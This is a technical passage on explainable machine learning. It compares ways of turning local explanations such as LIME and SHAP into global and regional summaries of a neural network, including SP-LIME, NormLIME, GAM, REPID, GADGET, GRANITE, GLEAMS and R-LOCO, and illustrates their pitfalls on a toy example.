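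Sivaprasad and colleagues report that most participants preferred global explanations. A clustering algorithm sorted participants into three groups: 11 people who strongly preferred local explanations, 16 who strongly preferred global ones but criticised the wording, and 22 who rated global explanations highest, but only slightly. This is rather weak evidence for a majority preference, because there was no significant preference overall. The algorithm also formed the groups partly from the ratings, so it would tend to find groups with different preferences even if the ratings were mostly noise.

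The errors also need careful interpretation, because the correct answer for a local explanation was the features in one rule, while for a global explanation it was every feature in the tree. The global task was therefore longer, and some people may have selected only the features that mattered for the patient they were considering. Many errors came from confusing one cholesterol measure with another. In the hard versions, phrases such as "even if he is not a heavy smoker" led about half of the participants or more to leave out that feature. Better wording might prevent both kinds of error.

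Most of the participants were also too young to be at risk of heart disease. They all saw the SHAP explanation first, so its scores may partly reflect a lack of practice. They read rules rather than plots, so it is hard to say whether PDPs and LIME charts would do better or worse.

The global explanation included the patient's own rule, so the study in effect compared a local explanation alone with local and global explanations together. Adding the global part did not make people more confident, on average, and it made them less accurate at naming the features. But the main reason to add it is to help people see what the model would do for another patient. Participants rated their own ability to do this, but nobody tested it by showing them a new patient and asking what the model would predict.

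## Global summaries built from local explanations

Comparing a PDP with a few local explanations leaves most cases unexamined. An analyst can instead explain hundreds or thousands of predictions and build a global summary from the explanations. The summary might be a short list of representative cases, an average score for each feature, a set of clusters, or a plot with one point per case. All of these leave something out, and several omit the sign of each effect, which is the most important thing to know about x1 in the example network.

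### Picking representative cases

LIME came with a method of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person has the patience to read only B explanations, and their *SP-LIME* ("submodular pick") chooses which ones:

1. Explain every case with LIME. Put the absolute coefficients into a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature.
2. Compute the importance of each feature j as I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), where the sum runs over all cases.
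3. Pick the case whose explanation covers the most importance, which means the sum of I_j over all features with a nonzero coefficient.
4. Keep adding the case that contributes the most importance from features not yet covered, until there are B cases.

Finding the best set of B cases is NP-hard, so it is impractical for large datasets. Repeatedly picking the case that adds the most coverage is fast and always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

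Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME by asking people recruited online to choose the better of two classifiers that separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One classifier relied on incidental features of the training data, such as email headers. It scored higher on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each person saw explanations of six documents, with up to six words per explanation. When the documents were chosen at random, 75% of people picked the better classifier, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people did much better when SP-LIME chose the documents.

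SP-LIME suits text better than tables. Each document contains only a few of the possible words, so different documents cover different features. In a table, every case has a value for every feature. If LIME gives all three features of the example network nonzero coefficients, the first case picked covers them all, so the second pick is arbitrary. Limiting each explanation to a few features helps, but W stores absolute values, so slopes of 3 and −3 still count the same. SP-LIME could therefore easily pick two cases with x2 = 1, and the reader would conclude that raising x1 always raises the output.

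SP-LIME also has to explain every case before it can choose which ones to show. With 10,000 cases and 5,000 perturbed cases for each, that takes 50 million predictions.

### Averaging LIME's coefficients

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, turn LIME explanations into a score for each feature. The score for feature j is

S_j = (1/n_j)·Σ_i |w_ij|·(|w_ij| / Σ_k |w_ik|),

where w_ij is the coefficient of feature j in the explanation of case i. The outer sum runs over only the n_j explanations that use the feature. The fraction in brackets is the feature's share of all the coefficients in that explanation, so a coefficient counts for more if it dominates its explanation.

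Because NormLIME divides by n_j, its score does not depend on how often LIME uses a feature. Suppose the absolute coefficients in every explanation add up to 1. Feature A has a coefficient of 0.1 in 1,000 explanations, and feature B has a coefficient of 0.5 in one. NormLIME gives A a score of 0.1·0.1 = 0.01 and B a score of 0.5·0.5 = 0.25, while SP-LIME gives A an importance of √100 = 10 and B an importance of √0.5 ≈ 0.7. NormLIME is therefore better at finding features that matter a lot in a few cases, but one noisy explanation could put a feature at the top of its list.

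Ahern and colleagues also compute the score separately for each class the network predicts. For a credit network, this would give one ranking for the applicants it accepts and another for those it rejects.

Ahern and colleagues tested these class-specific scores on a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each of 20 questions, participants saw four pictures of the same digit, each highlighting the pixels that a different method scored as important, and chose the picture that best showed what distinguishes the digit from the other nine. The 83 participants who passed the attention checks gave 939 votes to NormLIME, 438 to LIME, and 151 and 132 to two methods based on the network's gradients. The "LIME" scores differed slightly from SP-LIME's because they used the square root of the coefficients' summed squares instead of their summed absolute values.

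Participants clearly preferred NormLIME, but they judged whether a picture matched their own idea of a 3 or a 9, and they had no way of knowing which pixels the network used. If the network had relied on an odd corner of the image, they would probably have voted against a picture that showed this accurately.

Ahern and colleagues therefore also removed the pixels with the lowest scores and retrained the network. The retrained network was as accurate as the original when they removed the half of the pixels ranked lowest by either NormLIME or SHAP. When they removed 60% or more, accuracy was higher with SHAP's and LIME's rankings than with NormLIME's. Because the network is retrained, this test measures which pixels are needed to recognise digits, not which ones the original network relied on.

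### Clustering explanations

A single average can describe nobody if a network uses different features for different groups. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, cluster the local explanations instead. Their method, GAM (global attribution mapping), works with LIME or any other method that gives each feature a number:

1. Take absolute values and divide them by their sum, so that each explanation consists of shares that add up to 1.
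2. Measure the distance between every two explanations by comparing how they rank the features.
3. Sort the explanations into K clusters around *medoids*. A medoid is the real explanation with the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster.
4. Report each medoid together with the number of cases in its cluster.

The analyst can choose K with a silhouette score, which is high when explanations resemble their own cluster more than the others.

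Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on a problem with a known answer. The data had two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class in one group of cases, and only B did in the other. A neural network with four hidden units classified the cases with about 99% accuracy. From LIME explanations of 2,000 test cases, GAM found two clusters, one of 953 cases with a share of 0.93 for A and one of 1,047 cases with a share of 0.95 for B. When A was the predictive feature for 75% of cases, the cluster for A contained 72% of all cases.

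The result depended on the local explanation method. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case being explained, gave clusters of 610 and 1,390 on the balanced data. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the cluster sizes varied greatly with the choice of reference input, and there was no natural choice.

One of the two distance measures can also place nearly opposite explanations closer together than nearly identical ones. For each pair of features that two explanations rank in opposite orders, it adds the product of the pair's four shares, two from each explanation. Explanations with shares of (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) are therefore only 0.003 apart, while (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are 0.062 apart. This didn't cause problems in the test, where most explanations strongly favoured one feature, but it could when many features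 have similar shares.

GAM's user studies provide little evidence about whether the clusters are right. In one, 55 people saw a bar chart of GAM's importances for a credit network and had to remove the three least important features. They picked the three noise features 94% of the time, which mainly shows that they could read the chart. In the other, 55 credit modelling practitioners split almost evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference.

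GAM drops the sign in its first step. With a narrow kernel, the explanations of the example network give x1 a slope of either about 3 or about −3, and these slopes become identical without their signs. So GAM would not separate the cases with x2 = 1 from those with x2 = −1.

### Mean absolute SHAP values

The most common summary of this kind is the *mean absolute SHAP value*,

(1/N)·Σ_i |SHAP value of feature j for case i|,

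the average distance by which a feature moves a prediction, in either direction. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, scientists increasingly use it as a measure of global importance. One group they cite used it to choose 4 of 32 features of wastewater treatment plants for closer study, and another to identify the top 20 of 48 variables for predicting physiological age.

In the example network, the SHAP values of x1 and x2 are both 1.5·x1·x2, and the SHAP value of x3 is x3. The average of |x1| is 0.5 and |x2| is always 1, so the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.75 for x1 and x2 and 0.5 for x3. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, so x1 ranks above x3, unlike in a ranking based on PDPs. But x1 is only 1.5 times as important as x3 by this measure, compared with 9 times by permutation importance.

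There are two reasons for the gap. Permutation importance with squared error works on a squared scale, and it counts the interaction in full for both x1 and x2, while SHAP gives each of them half:

| Score | x1 | x3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean squared SHAP value | 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.25 |
| Mean squared full effect | 3 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 6 | 0.67 | 9 |

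Squaring raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.25. Counting the whole interaction doubles the effect of x1, which quadruples its square and brings the ratio to 9. Neither ratio is more correct, so an analyst who says that one feature is "nine times as important" should name the score.

The two scores can rank features differently even in an additive network, because the mean absolute SHAP value, like the ICE-based score, doesn't use the true outcomes.

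### Summary plots and dependence plots

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) argues that a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values mixes up how large an effect is with how common it is. Suppose a feature raises the output by 2 for 1% of people and has no effect on the rest. Its SHAP value is 1.98 for the 1% and −0.02 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is about 0.04. A feature that moves everyone's output up or down by 0.1 scores 0.1 and ranks higher, although the first feature has an effect about 20 times as large on the people it affects.

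The *SHAP summary plot* of Lundberg and colleagues replaces each bar in a feature importance chart with a row of dots, one per person. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low, and dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. In their plot for a model of mortality over twenty years, trained on 79 features of 14,407 Americans, many medical tests had low average importance but long tails of people whose results had a large effect on the prediction. The tails always pointed towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues take this to mean that abnormal measurements can be associated with early death in many ways, but with unusually long life in not many.

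A *SHAP dependence plot* shows each person's SHAP value for one feature against their value of that feature. Since the points follow the PDP when the model is additive, vertical spread is a sign of interactions. In the mortality data, the SHAP value for a systolic blood pressure of 180 varied a lot between people. Colouring the points by age showed that it varied because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. A PDP would have shown only the average predicted risk at 180.

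The dependence plot for x1 in the example network is a cross. The points with x2 = 1 lie on a line with slope 1.5, and the points with x2 = −1 lie on a line with slope −1.5. The ICE curves have slopes of 3 and −3, so the plot shows the right pattern, but its slopes are half as steep.

Lundberg and colleagues split each SHAP value into the feature's main effect and its share of each interaction with another feature, so that they could plot interactions separately. In the mortality model, the plot of the interaction between age and sex showed that the gap in risk between men and women was widest at about age 60.

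They also cluster people by their SHAP values. This puts every feature in the units of the output, so features measured in years and kilograms can be compared. Unlike GAM, they keep the signs of the values. But the clusters can still mix cases that the network treats differently. In the example network, the cases (0.5, 1, 0.2) and (−0.5, −1, 0.2) both have SHAP values of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.2, so they would fall in the same cluster, even though raising x1 increases the output for the first and decreases it for the second.

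SHAP can divide a model's loss, instead of its prediction, among its input features. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on a year of hospital data to predict how long procedures take, then monitored it for three more years. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the monitoring period. The swap wasn't visible in the overall error, but a plot of the room 6 feature's contribution to the loss clearly showed when it began.

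### What this costs for a neural network

None of these results comes from a neural network. Lundberg and colleagues used gradient boosted trees, for which they found an algorithm that computes exact SHAP values quickly. Their kidney disease data covered 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features. They estimated that black-box methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain it, and over three years to compute the interactions. Those estimates date from 2019 and apply to tree models, so they are only a rough guide to neural networks today.

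For a neural network, the main choices are KernelSHAP, which needs only predictions, and Deep SHAP, which is faster but needs the weights. If KernelSHAP uses 2,000 sampled feature sets and 100 background cases, each explanation takes 200,000 predictions. For 10,000 cases, explaining the credit card network would take 2 billion predictions, while shuffling each of its 23 features once would take 230,000.

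Explaining a random sample of cases is usually enough to estimate averages. With 500 cases, the mean absolute SHAP value of x1 in the example would typically be within 0.02 of 0.75. A sample is much less reliable for the rare effects that summary plots are good at showing, since 500 random cases have a 61% chance of entirely missing a group that makes up 0.1% of the data.

Sampling error in the SHAP values themselves doesn't average out, because taking absolute values turns errors in both directions into positive numbers. If a feature's true SHAP value is always 0 but the estimates have a typical error of 0.1, its mean absolute value will be about 0.08, no matter how many cases the analyst explains. A low-ranked feature's entire score may therefore be noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that there is no known bound on how far KernelSHAP's estimates are from the true SHAP values.

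### When a score of zero is wrong

The ring example of Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that a feature can be unsafe to delete even if its SHAP value is zero for every case.

The same thing happens with just four equally common cases, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which form a very coarse ring. Let

f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²).

On the four cases, f is simply equal to x1, because x1 is 0 whenever x2 isn't. For the case (1, 0), the expected predictions with marginal masking are:

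| Known features | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x1 | −1 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 |

The −1 comes from inputs that are not in the data. SHAP combines x1 = 1 with every value of x2 in the data, half of which are 1 or −1, and f is −3 at (1, 1) and (1, −1). x1 gets −1 if it comes first in the order and 1 if it comes last, so its SHAP value is 0. The same holds for (−1, 0), and in the other two cases both features get 0.

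So the mean absolute SHAP value is 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. An analyst who deleted x1 would lose the only feature she needs and could not predict anything from x2 alone.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program that made the outputs vary as much as possible with the first feature while keeping that feature's SHAP value at zero on the data. Ordinary training does not force a network to satisfy such a constraint exactly, so the examples show that the inference is invalid, but not that it often fails.

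The remedy is to check SHAP values on the *extended support*, which contains every combination of the values that the features take separately. In the small example, it has nine points instead of four. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a function ignores a feature everywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point there. At (1, 1), the SHAP value of x1 is −2, so x1 cannot be removed.

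In practice, an analyst shuffles each column of the table independently and gives the shuffled table to KernelSHAP, which needs no changes. In the small example, this raises the score of x1 from 0 to 0.5, equal to the score of x2.

Scores are rarely exactly zero in practice, so a second theorem covers small scores. For a function with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled cases is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use that feature matches the original with a mean squared error below d²·ε. A similar theorem holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, regardless of how well KernelSHAP approximates SHAP.

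These bounds are loose. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so for the 23 features of the credit card network, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0005. The error is also averaged over the shuffled cases, so if realistic combinations make up only 1% of them, the error on real cases could be about 100 times the average.

Shuffling also changes what the scores describe. In a table of hospital data, a feature could rank highly because of how the network handles patients who can't exist. The shuffled scores are therefore suitable for deciding whether to delete a feature, but they are a poor description of how the network handles real patients. Ordinary SHAP values describe that better, even though they also use inputs unlike the real data.

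Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist even for deleting features. In the small example, the permutation importance of x1 is 3, which alone shows that the zero is misleading. Refitting without x1 would raise the mean squared error from 0 to 0.5. Either check takes less computation than running KernelSHAP on a large shuffled table.

### Reporting direction and uncertainty

A ranking by mean absolute SHAP value has no signs or error bars. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing both alongside it. The method selects the features with the highest scores, then fits a linear regression to the model's predictions (not the true outcomes), with every variable rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table reports each feature's SHAP score, its coefficient and a confidence interval. It also reports the share of variation in the predictions that the regression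 reproduces, and how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the cases.

For the example network with 1,000 cases, the main columns would look roughly like this:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | 95% interval | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.08 to 0.08 | Ambiguous |
| x2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.06 to 0.06 | Ambiguous |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.26 to 0.38 | Positive |

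The regression reproduces only 10% of the variation. This result is much more useful than the ranking alone because it shows that the two most important features have no overall direction and that a linear summary misses most of what the network does.

Kim and colleagues found a similar case in a random forest that predicts California house prices. Median income ranked first and had a clearly positive coefficient of 0.78. Average occupancy ranked second, but its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07, and changed a lot between resamples. From the ranking alone, a reader might have assumed that crowded housing strongly raises or lowers the predicted price.

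Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals don't account for the analyst using the same cases to select the features. The intervals also describe one trained model, so they don't show how much the coefficients would change if the analyst trained it again. The tests on real data all used random forests.

The label "ambiguous" also does not show why no direction is given. A feature whose effect rises and then falls would get the same label as x1, whose effect depends on x2. Kim and colleagues suggest making separate tables for subgroups when one table is too coarse. Splitting the example data by x2 would give x1 a coefficient of 0.95 in one table and −0.95 in the other, and both regressions would fit perfectly.

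## Explaining the network region by region

Linear summaries fit the example network perfectly if an analyst makes a separate one for each value of x2. The same idea works for PDPs, importance scores and SHAP values. A *regional explanation* is a global summary of one part of the data, in which the features affect the network's predictions in similar ways across cases. If the analyst picks the parts well, one curve per feature describes every case in a part. Several algorithms search for such parts automatically, but only some have been tried on neural networks.

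### One split on the example network

Among cases with the same x2, the example network is additive and all the ICE curves of x1 have the same slope, so the regional PDP has that slope too. The slope is 3 when x2 = 1 and −3 when x2 = −1.

To compute regional SHAP values for the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0.2, the analyst averages only over cases with x2 = 1. Their average prediction is still 0, but knowing x1 alone now raises the expected prediction to 1.5. Learning x2 adds nothing, because x2 = 1 for every case in the region.

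| Explanation | Whole dataset | Cases with x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PDP slope of x1 | 0 | 3 |
| LIME slope of x1, no distance weighting | 0 | 3 |
| SHAP values of x1, x2, x3 for the example case | 0.75, 0.75, 0.2 | 1.5, 0, 0.2 |
| Permutation importance of x1, x2, x3 | 6, 6, 0.67 | 6, 0, 0.67 |

The regional explanations agree. The SHAP values lie on the regional PDPs, and each feature's importance is twice the variance of its curve. Unlike the global PDP, the regional PDPs don't depend on how many cases have x2 = 1.

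However, x2 now has an importance of 0 in both regions, although flipping it would change the example prediction from 1.7 to −1.3. The rule that defines the regions now accounts for its whole effect. Someone who saw only a bar chart for one region would conclude that x2 doesn't matter. The analyst therefore has to print the rule above every regional plot, and should also report how a prediction changes when a case crosses the boundary.

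Regions also change the average prediction that SHAP values are measured against. If the analyst had split on x3 at 0 instead, that average would be 0.5 for cases with x3 > 0, and the SHAP value of x3 in the example case would be −0.3 instead of 0.2. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant in a low-income region might read that her income counted in her favour, because it is high for that region.

### Searching for the split

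The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand that x2 is the right feature. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, find it by making the ICE curves within each region as similar as possible:

1. Compute the ICE curve of one chosen feature for every case, and subtract each curve's own average.
2. Try splitting the cases at every threshold of every other feature.
3. For each split, add up the squared distances between the curves and the average curve of their region.
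4. Keep the split with the smallest total, then repeat the search inside each region.

They prove that this total depends only on interactions with the chosen feature. For x1 in the example, the centred curves are 3v and −3v. Their squared distance from the flat PDP is 9v², which averages 3. A split on x2 reduces this to 0, while a split on x3 leaves it at 3.

In one test, Herbinger and colleagues drew 500 cases from a formula in which the slope of x2 was −8, plus 8 if x1 was positive, plus 16 if x3 was 0. They trained a random forest on these cases and used REPID to explain it. REPID first split on x3, which removed 83.5% of the spread between the curves, and then split both halves on x1. Together, the splits produced four regions and removed 97.5% of the spread.

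An older method, VINE, clusters the ICE curves first and then looks for a rule that describes each cluster. On the same forest, it worked well with two clusters. With five clusters, which it merged into three, some groups still mixed curves of different shapes. REPID avoids this problem because it considers only groups that a simple rule can define.

On real data, more of the spread between the curves remained within REPID's regions. For a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, REPID split the effect of age by sex, ticket class, fare and port of embarkation. Among men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply between birth and the twenties. Women who travelled in the higher classes or paid a high fare had a high predicted chance at every age. These regions removed only 64% of the spread. Neither this test nor the previous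 one used a neural network.

### One set of regions for every feature

REPID explains one feature at a time, so the regions for age may differ from those for fare. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalises REPID into a method called GADGET, which adds up the spread over several features and finds one set of regions for all of them. Instead of ICE curves, GADGET can use SHAP values or the slopes behind ALE curves.

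The GADGET paper tested the method on a neural network, using a function very close to the example. The outcome was 3·x1 + x3 when x3 was positive and −3·x1 + x3 otherwise, plus noise. A network with one hidden layer of 10 units was trained on 500 cases and explained 94% of the variance in new data. The global PDP of x1 was nearly flat. GADGET made a single split, at x3 = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the spread for x1 and 99% for all three features together. The method therefore works on a trained network that only approximates the formula, at least when there is one sharp interaction to find.

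In a second version, x1 equaled x3 plus a little noise. The network was almost as accurate, and GADGET still split on x3. But the ICE curves now ran through combinations absent from the training data, such as a low x1 with a high x3. The ALE version found approximately the right boundary without evaluating the network on such combinations.

The analyst has to recalculate SHAP values after every split. If she only sorts the existing values into regions, they still describe the whole dataset. In the example network, the slopes for x1 would stay at half those of the regional PDPs, and x2 would keep its 0.75. Herbinger and colleagues found the same halved slopes in their network. They add that skipping the recalculation makes the search less likely to detect interactions among three or more features.

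Another danger is splitting on noise. One proposed check is to shuffle the true outcomes, retrain the model and measure the spread again. Shuffling preserves the correlations among the features but breaks their link to the outcomes, so any remaining spread comes from chance. After many repetitions, the analyst searches for regions using only the features whose original spread clearly exceeds the spread from the shuffled data. Retraining a large network this many times may be impractical.

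### Splitting until two explanations agree

GRANITE makes the goal more explicit: the analyst picks two explanations of the same behaviour, and the algorithm looks for regions in which they differ as little as possible. Pure effects leave out interactions, while full effects count them completely. The disagreement between the two is their average squared gap, summed over the features. In the example network, x1 and x2 each contribute 3, so the disagreement starts at 6. Splitting on x1 at 0 would lower it to 1.5, and splitting on x2 lowers it to 0.

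To avoid running the network again for every possible split, GRANITE first combines each feature value with every row of the table and stores the network's predictions. With 1,000 cases and 10 features, this takes 10 million predictions. It then uses the stored predictions to evaluate all the splits, up to a maximum depth. Afterwards it removes splits that reduce the disagreement too little to justify an extra region. The storage grows with the square of the number of cases, so Herbinger and colleagues used a sample of 1,000.

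The main demonstration of GRANITE explains a gradient boosting model that predicts hourly Capital Bikeshare rentals in 2011 and 2012. GRANITE compared ICE curves with PDPs and produced three regions, based on the hour and whether it was a working day. Predicted rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A global curve for the hour would blur these two patterns together.

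The importance scores also changed between regions. The working-day feature affected the predictions only through interactions with other features. After the early morning, temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days, while the year dominated on working days.

GRANITE can also compare marginal with conditional explanations, to find regions where correlations between features matter less. This can help with the network whose two sensors always agree. That network computes u + 10·ReLU(u − v − 1), and the ReLU is off in every real case. If the analyst splits the data at u = 0, both sensors lie between −1 and 0 in one region and between 0 and 1 in the other. Mixing rows within a region can then never make u exceed v by more than 1, so the ReLU stays off. The regional PDPs are therefore correct, with a slope of 1 for u and 0 for v. Conditional explanations would still attribute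 some of the output to v.

The algorithm searched for regions where the two explanations agree, so their agreement there is not independent evidence that they are right. The agreement does mean that choosing between them no longer makes much difference in these regions.

### A simpler copy of the network

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, build a simplified copy of the network and read all the explanations from the copy. The method works like this:

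1. Spread points evenly over the full range of every feature, and run the network on them.
2. Fit a linear model to all the points.
3. Sort the points by each feature in turn and keep a running total of how far the linear model is off. Split where this total is largest.
4. Repeat within each cell until the linear model explains 95% of the variance there or the cell has too few points.

The coefficients in a case's cell are its local explanation. A feature's global importance is the average absolute value of its coefficient over all cells, weighted by their volume, so slopes of 3 and −3 don't cancel. The copy can also show how the prediction would change if one feature changed. None of this requires running the network again.

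The weakness is that the points cover the whole range evenly, whether or not any real cases are nearby. With the two sensors, the ReLU is on in one eighth of the square the points fill. A perfect copy would have a coefficient of −10 for v in that eighth and 0 elsewhere, so the importance of v would be 1.25, even though v has no separate effect in any real case.

GLEAMS also assumes that every feature is continuous. If it were applied to the example network anyway, it would sample values of x2 between −1 and 1, where the network's output is 3·|x1 + x2| + x3 − 3. This function has a fold along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 0. Cells with sides parallel to the axes can only follow a diagonal in small steps, so GLEAMS would need many cells, while the real data need only two.

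Visani and colleagues tested GLEAMS on boosted trees and on neural networks with two hidden layers of 264 units each. They measured whether features with high scores were also the ones whose variation changed the prediction most, both within the case's cell and over the feature's whole range. A value of 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. They also trained networks on only some of the features, and checked what share of those features each method ranked at the top. These are the results for the neural networks:

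| Data and test | LIME | SHAP | PDP | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, within the cell | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Wine, whole range | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Wine, features found | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| House prices, within the cell | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| House prices, whole range | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| House prices, features found | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
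| Parkinson's disease, within the cell | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's disease, whole range | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Parkinson's disease, features found | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

GLEAMS did well on the wine data but badly on the other two datasets. Within its own cells, its scores for the house price network were slightly worse than random. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of features, which makes the network's surface more complex. They expect more points to help, but did not have time to test this. Their summary that GLEAMS is on par with existing methods seems too generous for neural networks.

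### Grouping cases by what they lose

Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO as an alternative to LIME and SHAP. It groups cases by leave-one-covariate-out importance, which is how much each case's loss changes when the analyst refits the model without a feature. Cases with similar changes form a cluster, and the explanation of a case is its cluster's average change for each feature. A new case joins the cluster whose members it most resembles.

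They tested R-LOCO on three functions in which different features matter in different regions. The simplest is the function described earlier that switches between two linear formulas at x6 = 0. The second also has squares and square roots, and the third has products of two features that switch on and off. The scores show how many of the truly relevant features each method ranked at the top, averaged over 50 runs:

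| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the feature values instead | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO clearly beat the other methods on the first two functions. On the third function, the gap between 67% and 94% comes from imperfect clusters. The test ignores the sign of each score and leaves out the features that switch between regions, which favors R-LOCO.

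A more serious problem is that R-LOCO cannot distinguish the cases (0.5, 1, 0.2) and (0.5, −1, 0.2) in the example network, although x1 has opposite effects in them. In both cases, the best prediction without x1 is x3, so the squared error rises by 9·x1². It rises by the same amount without x2. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge this failure for a similar function, x2 multiplied by the sign of x1. They suggest adding the signed difference between the full model's prediction and the prediction without the feature.

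That doesn't solve the problem here. The signed difference for x1 is 3·x1·x2, which is 1.5 for both (0.5, 1, 0.2) and (−0.5, −1, 0.2), so the new clusters would still mix slopes of 3 and −3. The same problem occurs with their own function when x2 is positive and negative equally often. The analyst needs slopes or whole ICE curves to separate such cases.

Amoukou and Brunel also compared methods on diabetes and California housing data, using boosted trees. They set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became. Zeroing the features R-LOCO chose hurt predictions the most throughout on the diabetes data, and for the top three features on the housing data. Clustering SHAP values worked no better than ordinary SHAP. They didn't test R-LOCO on a trained neural network.

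The refitting matters more than these scores to someone who wants to explain a particular network. As with other refitting methods, both sensors that always agree would get 0 in every cluster, so R-LOCO measures a property of the data rather than how this network uses it. Amoukou and Brunel see an advantage in that the method needs only a table of inputs and outputs and can even explain data without a model.

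### How many regions

Herbinger and colleagues measured how quickly disagreement falls as the number of regions grows, using a feed-forward network trained on the bike data. GRANITE chose the regions on training cases, and the figures show how much of the original disagreement remained on test cases, averaged over five runs:

| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
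| ICE curves and PDPs | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Permutation importance with and without interactions | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| PDPs with marginal and conditional masking | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Permutation importance, ordinary and conditional | 21% | 9% | 2% |

The results for boosted trees and random forests were similar. A single split removed most of the disagreement, and going from four regions to eight removed little more. This is the best evidence that a few regions can be enough for a neural network on real data, but it comes from one dataset with an unusually clear division between working days and other days.

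More regions also give the analyst more to read. Using eight regions for the credit card network, which has 23 features, would produce 184 curves and eight rules with up to three conditions each. The analyst can reduce the number of curves by keeping a single global curve for any feature whose ICE curves coincide.

Small regions also make some scores unreliable. In the example network, the regional importance of x1 is 6. An estimate from 500 cases would typically be off by about 0.24, even if the analyst combined every pair of rows. With 20 cases, the minimum that Herbinger and colleagues allow by default, the typical error is about 1.3. PDPs are less affected, because a few cases are enough to draw the right curve if they really behave alike.

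If every case had its own region, the regional average would equal the case's prediction, and all its SHAP values would be 0. The curves would fit perfectly, but the rule defining each region would have to contain the whole explanation.

The boundaries can also be unstable. REPID, GADGET and GRANITE build decision trees, and a small change in the data can change a tree's first split and everything below it. In repeated simulations, REPID ranked the interacting features consistently, but that doesn't show that the thresholds are stable. An analyst can check by resampling the cases, repeating the search, and counting how often the first split uses the same feature and a similar threshold.

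REPID splits again only if the improvement is at least a chosen fraction of the previous one, but there is no correct value for this fraction. A sensible approach is to add regions until the disagreement on unseen cases stops falling much, then report how much disagreement remains and the number of cases in each region.

### Interactions that need many regions

Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly, as Herbinger and colleagues point out for GRANITE. In the example network, the effect of x2 changes gradually because its size is proportional to x1, which is continuous. Since REPID can't split on the feature it is explaining, it has to cut x1 into intervals. With K equal intervals, the remaining spread is 3/K², so two regions leave 25% of the original spread, four leave 6% and eight leave 1.6%.

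These boundaries between regions are artificial. With two regions, the PDP of x2 has a slope of 1.5 when x1 is positive and −1.5 when it is negative. Cases with x1 = 0.01 and x1 = −0.01 would get opposite explanations, although their true slopes, 0.03 and −0.03, are almost equal.

A step-by-step search can also miss regions that only appear after two splits. Suppose a network computes 3·x1·x2·x4, where x2 and x4 are each −1 or 1 with equal chance. The slope of x1 is 3 when x2 and x4 match and −3 when they don't. Splitting on x2 or x4 alone leaves both slopes equally common in each half. Neither split is an improvement by REPID's measure, so REPID would stop, although splitting on both would give four regions that fit perfectly. GRANITE would find them because it also counts the disagreement about x2, which disappears after a split on x2.

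When an interaction is gradual, it may be better to leave it in the explanation. GRANITE can keep interactions between two features and remove only those among three or more. With this setting, it split the bike data only once, into working days and other days. For each region, a surface showed how the hour and the temperature jointly affected rentals. Temperature mattered most in the afternoon on non-working days and at commuting times on working days. Readers have to interpret surfaces instead of curves, but for only two regions.
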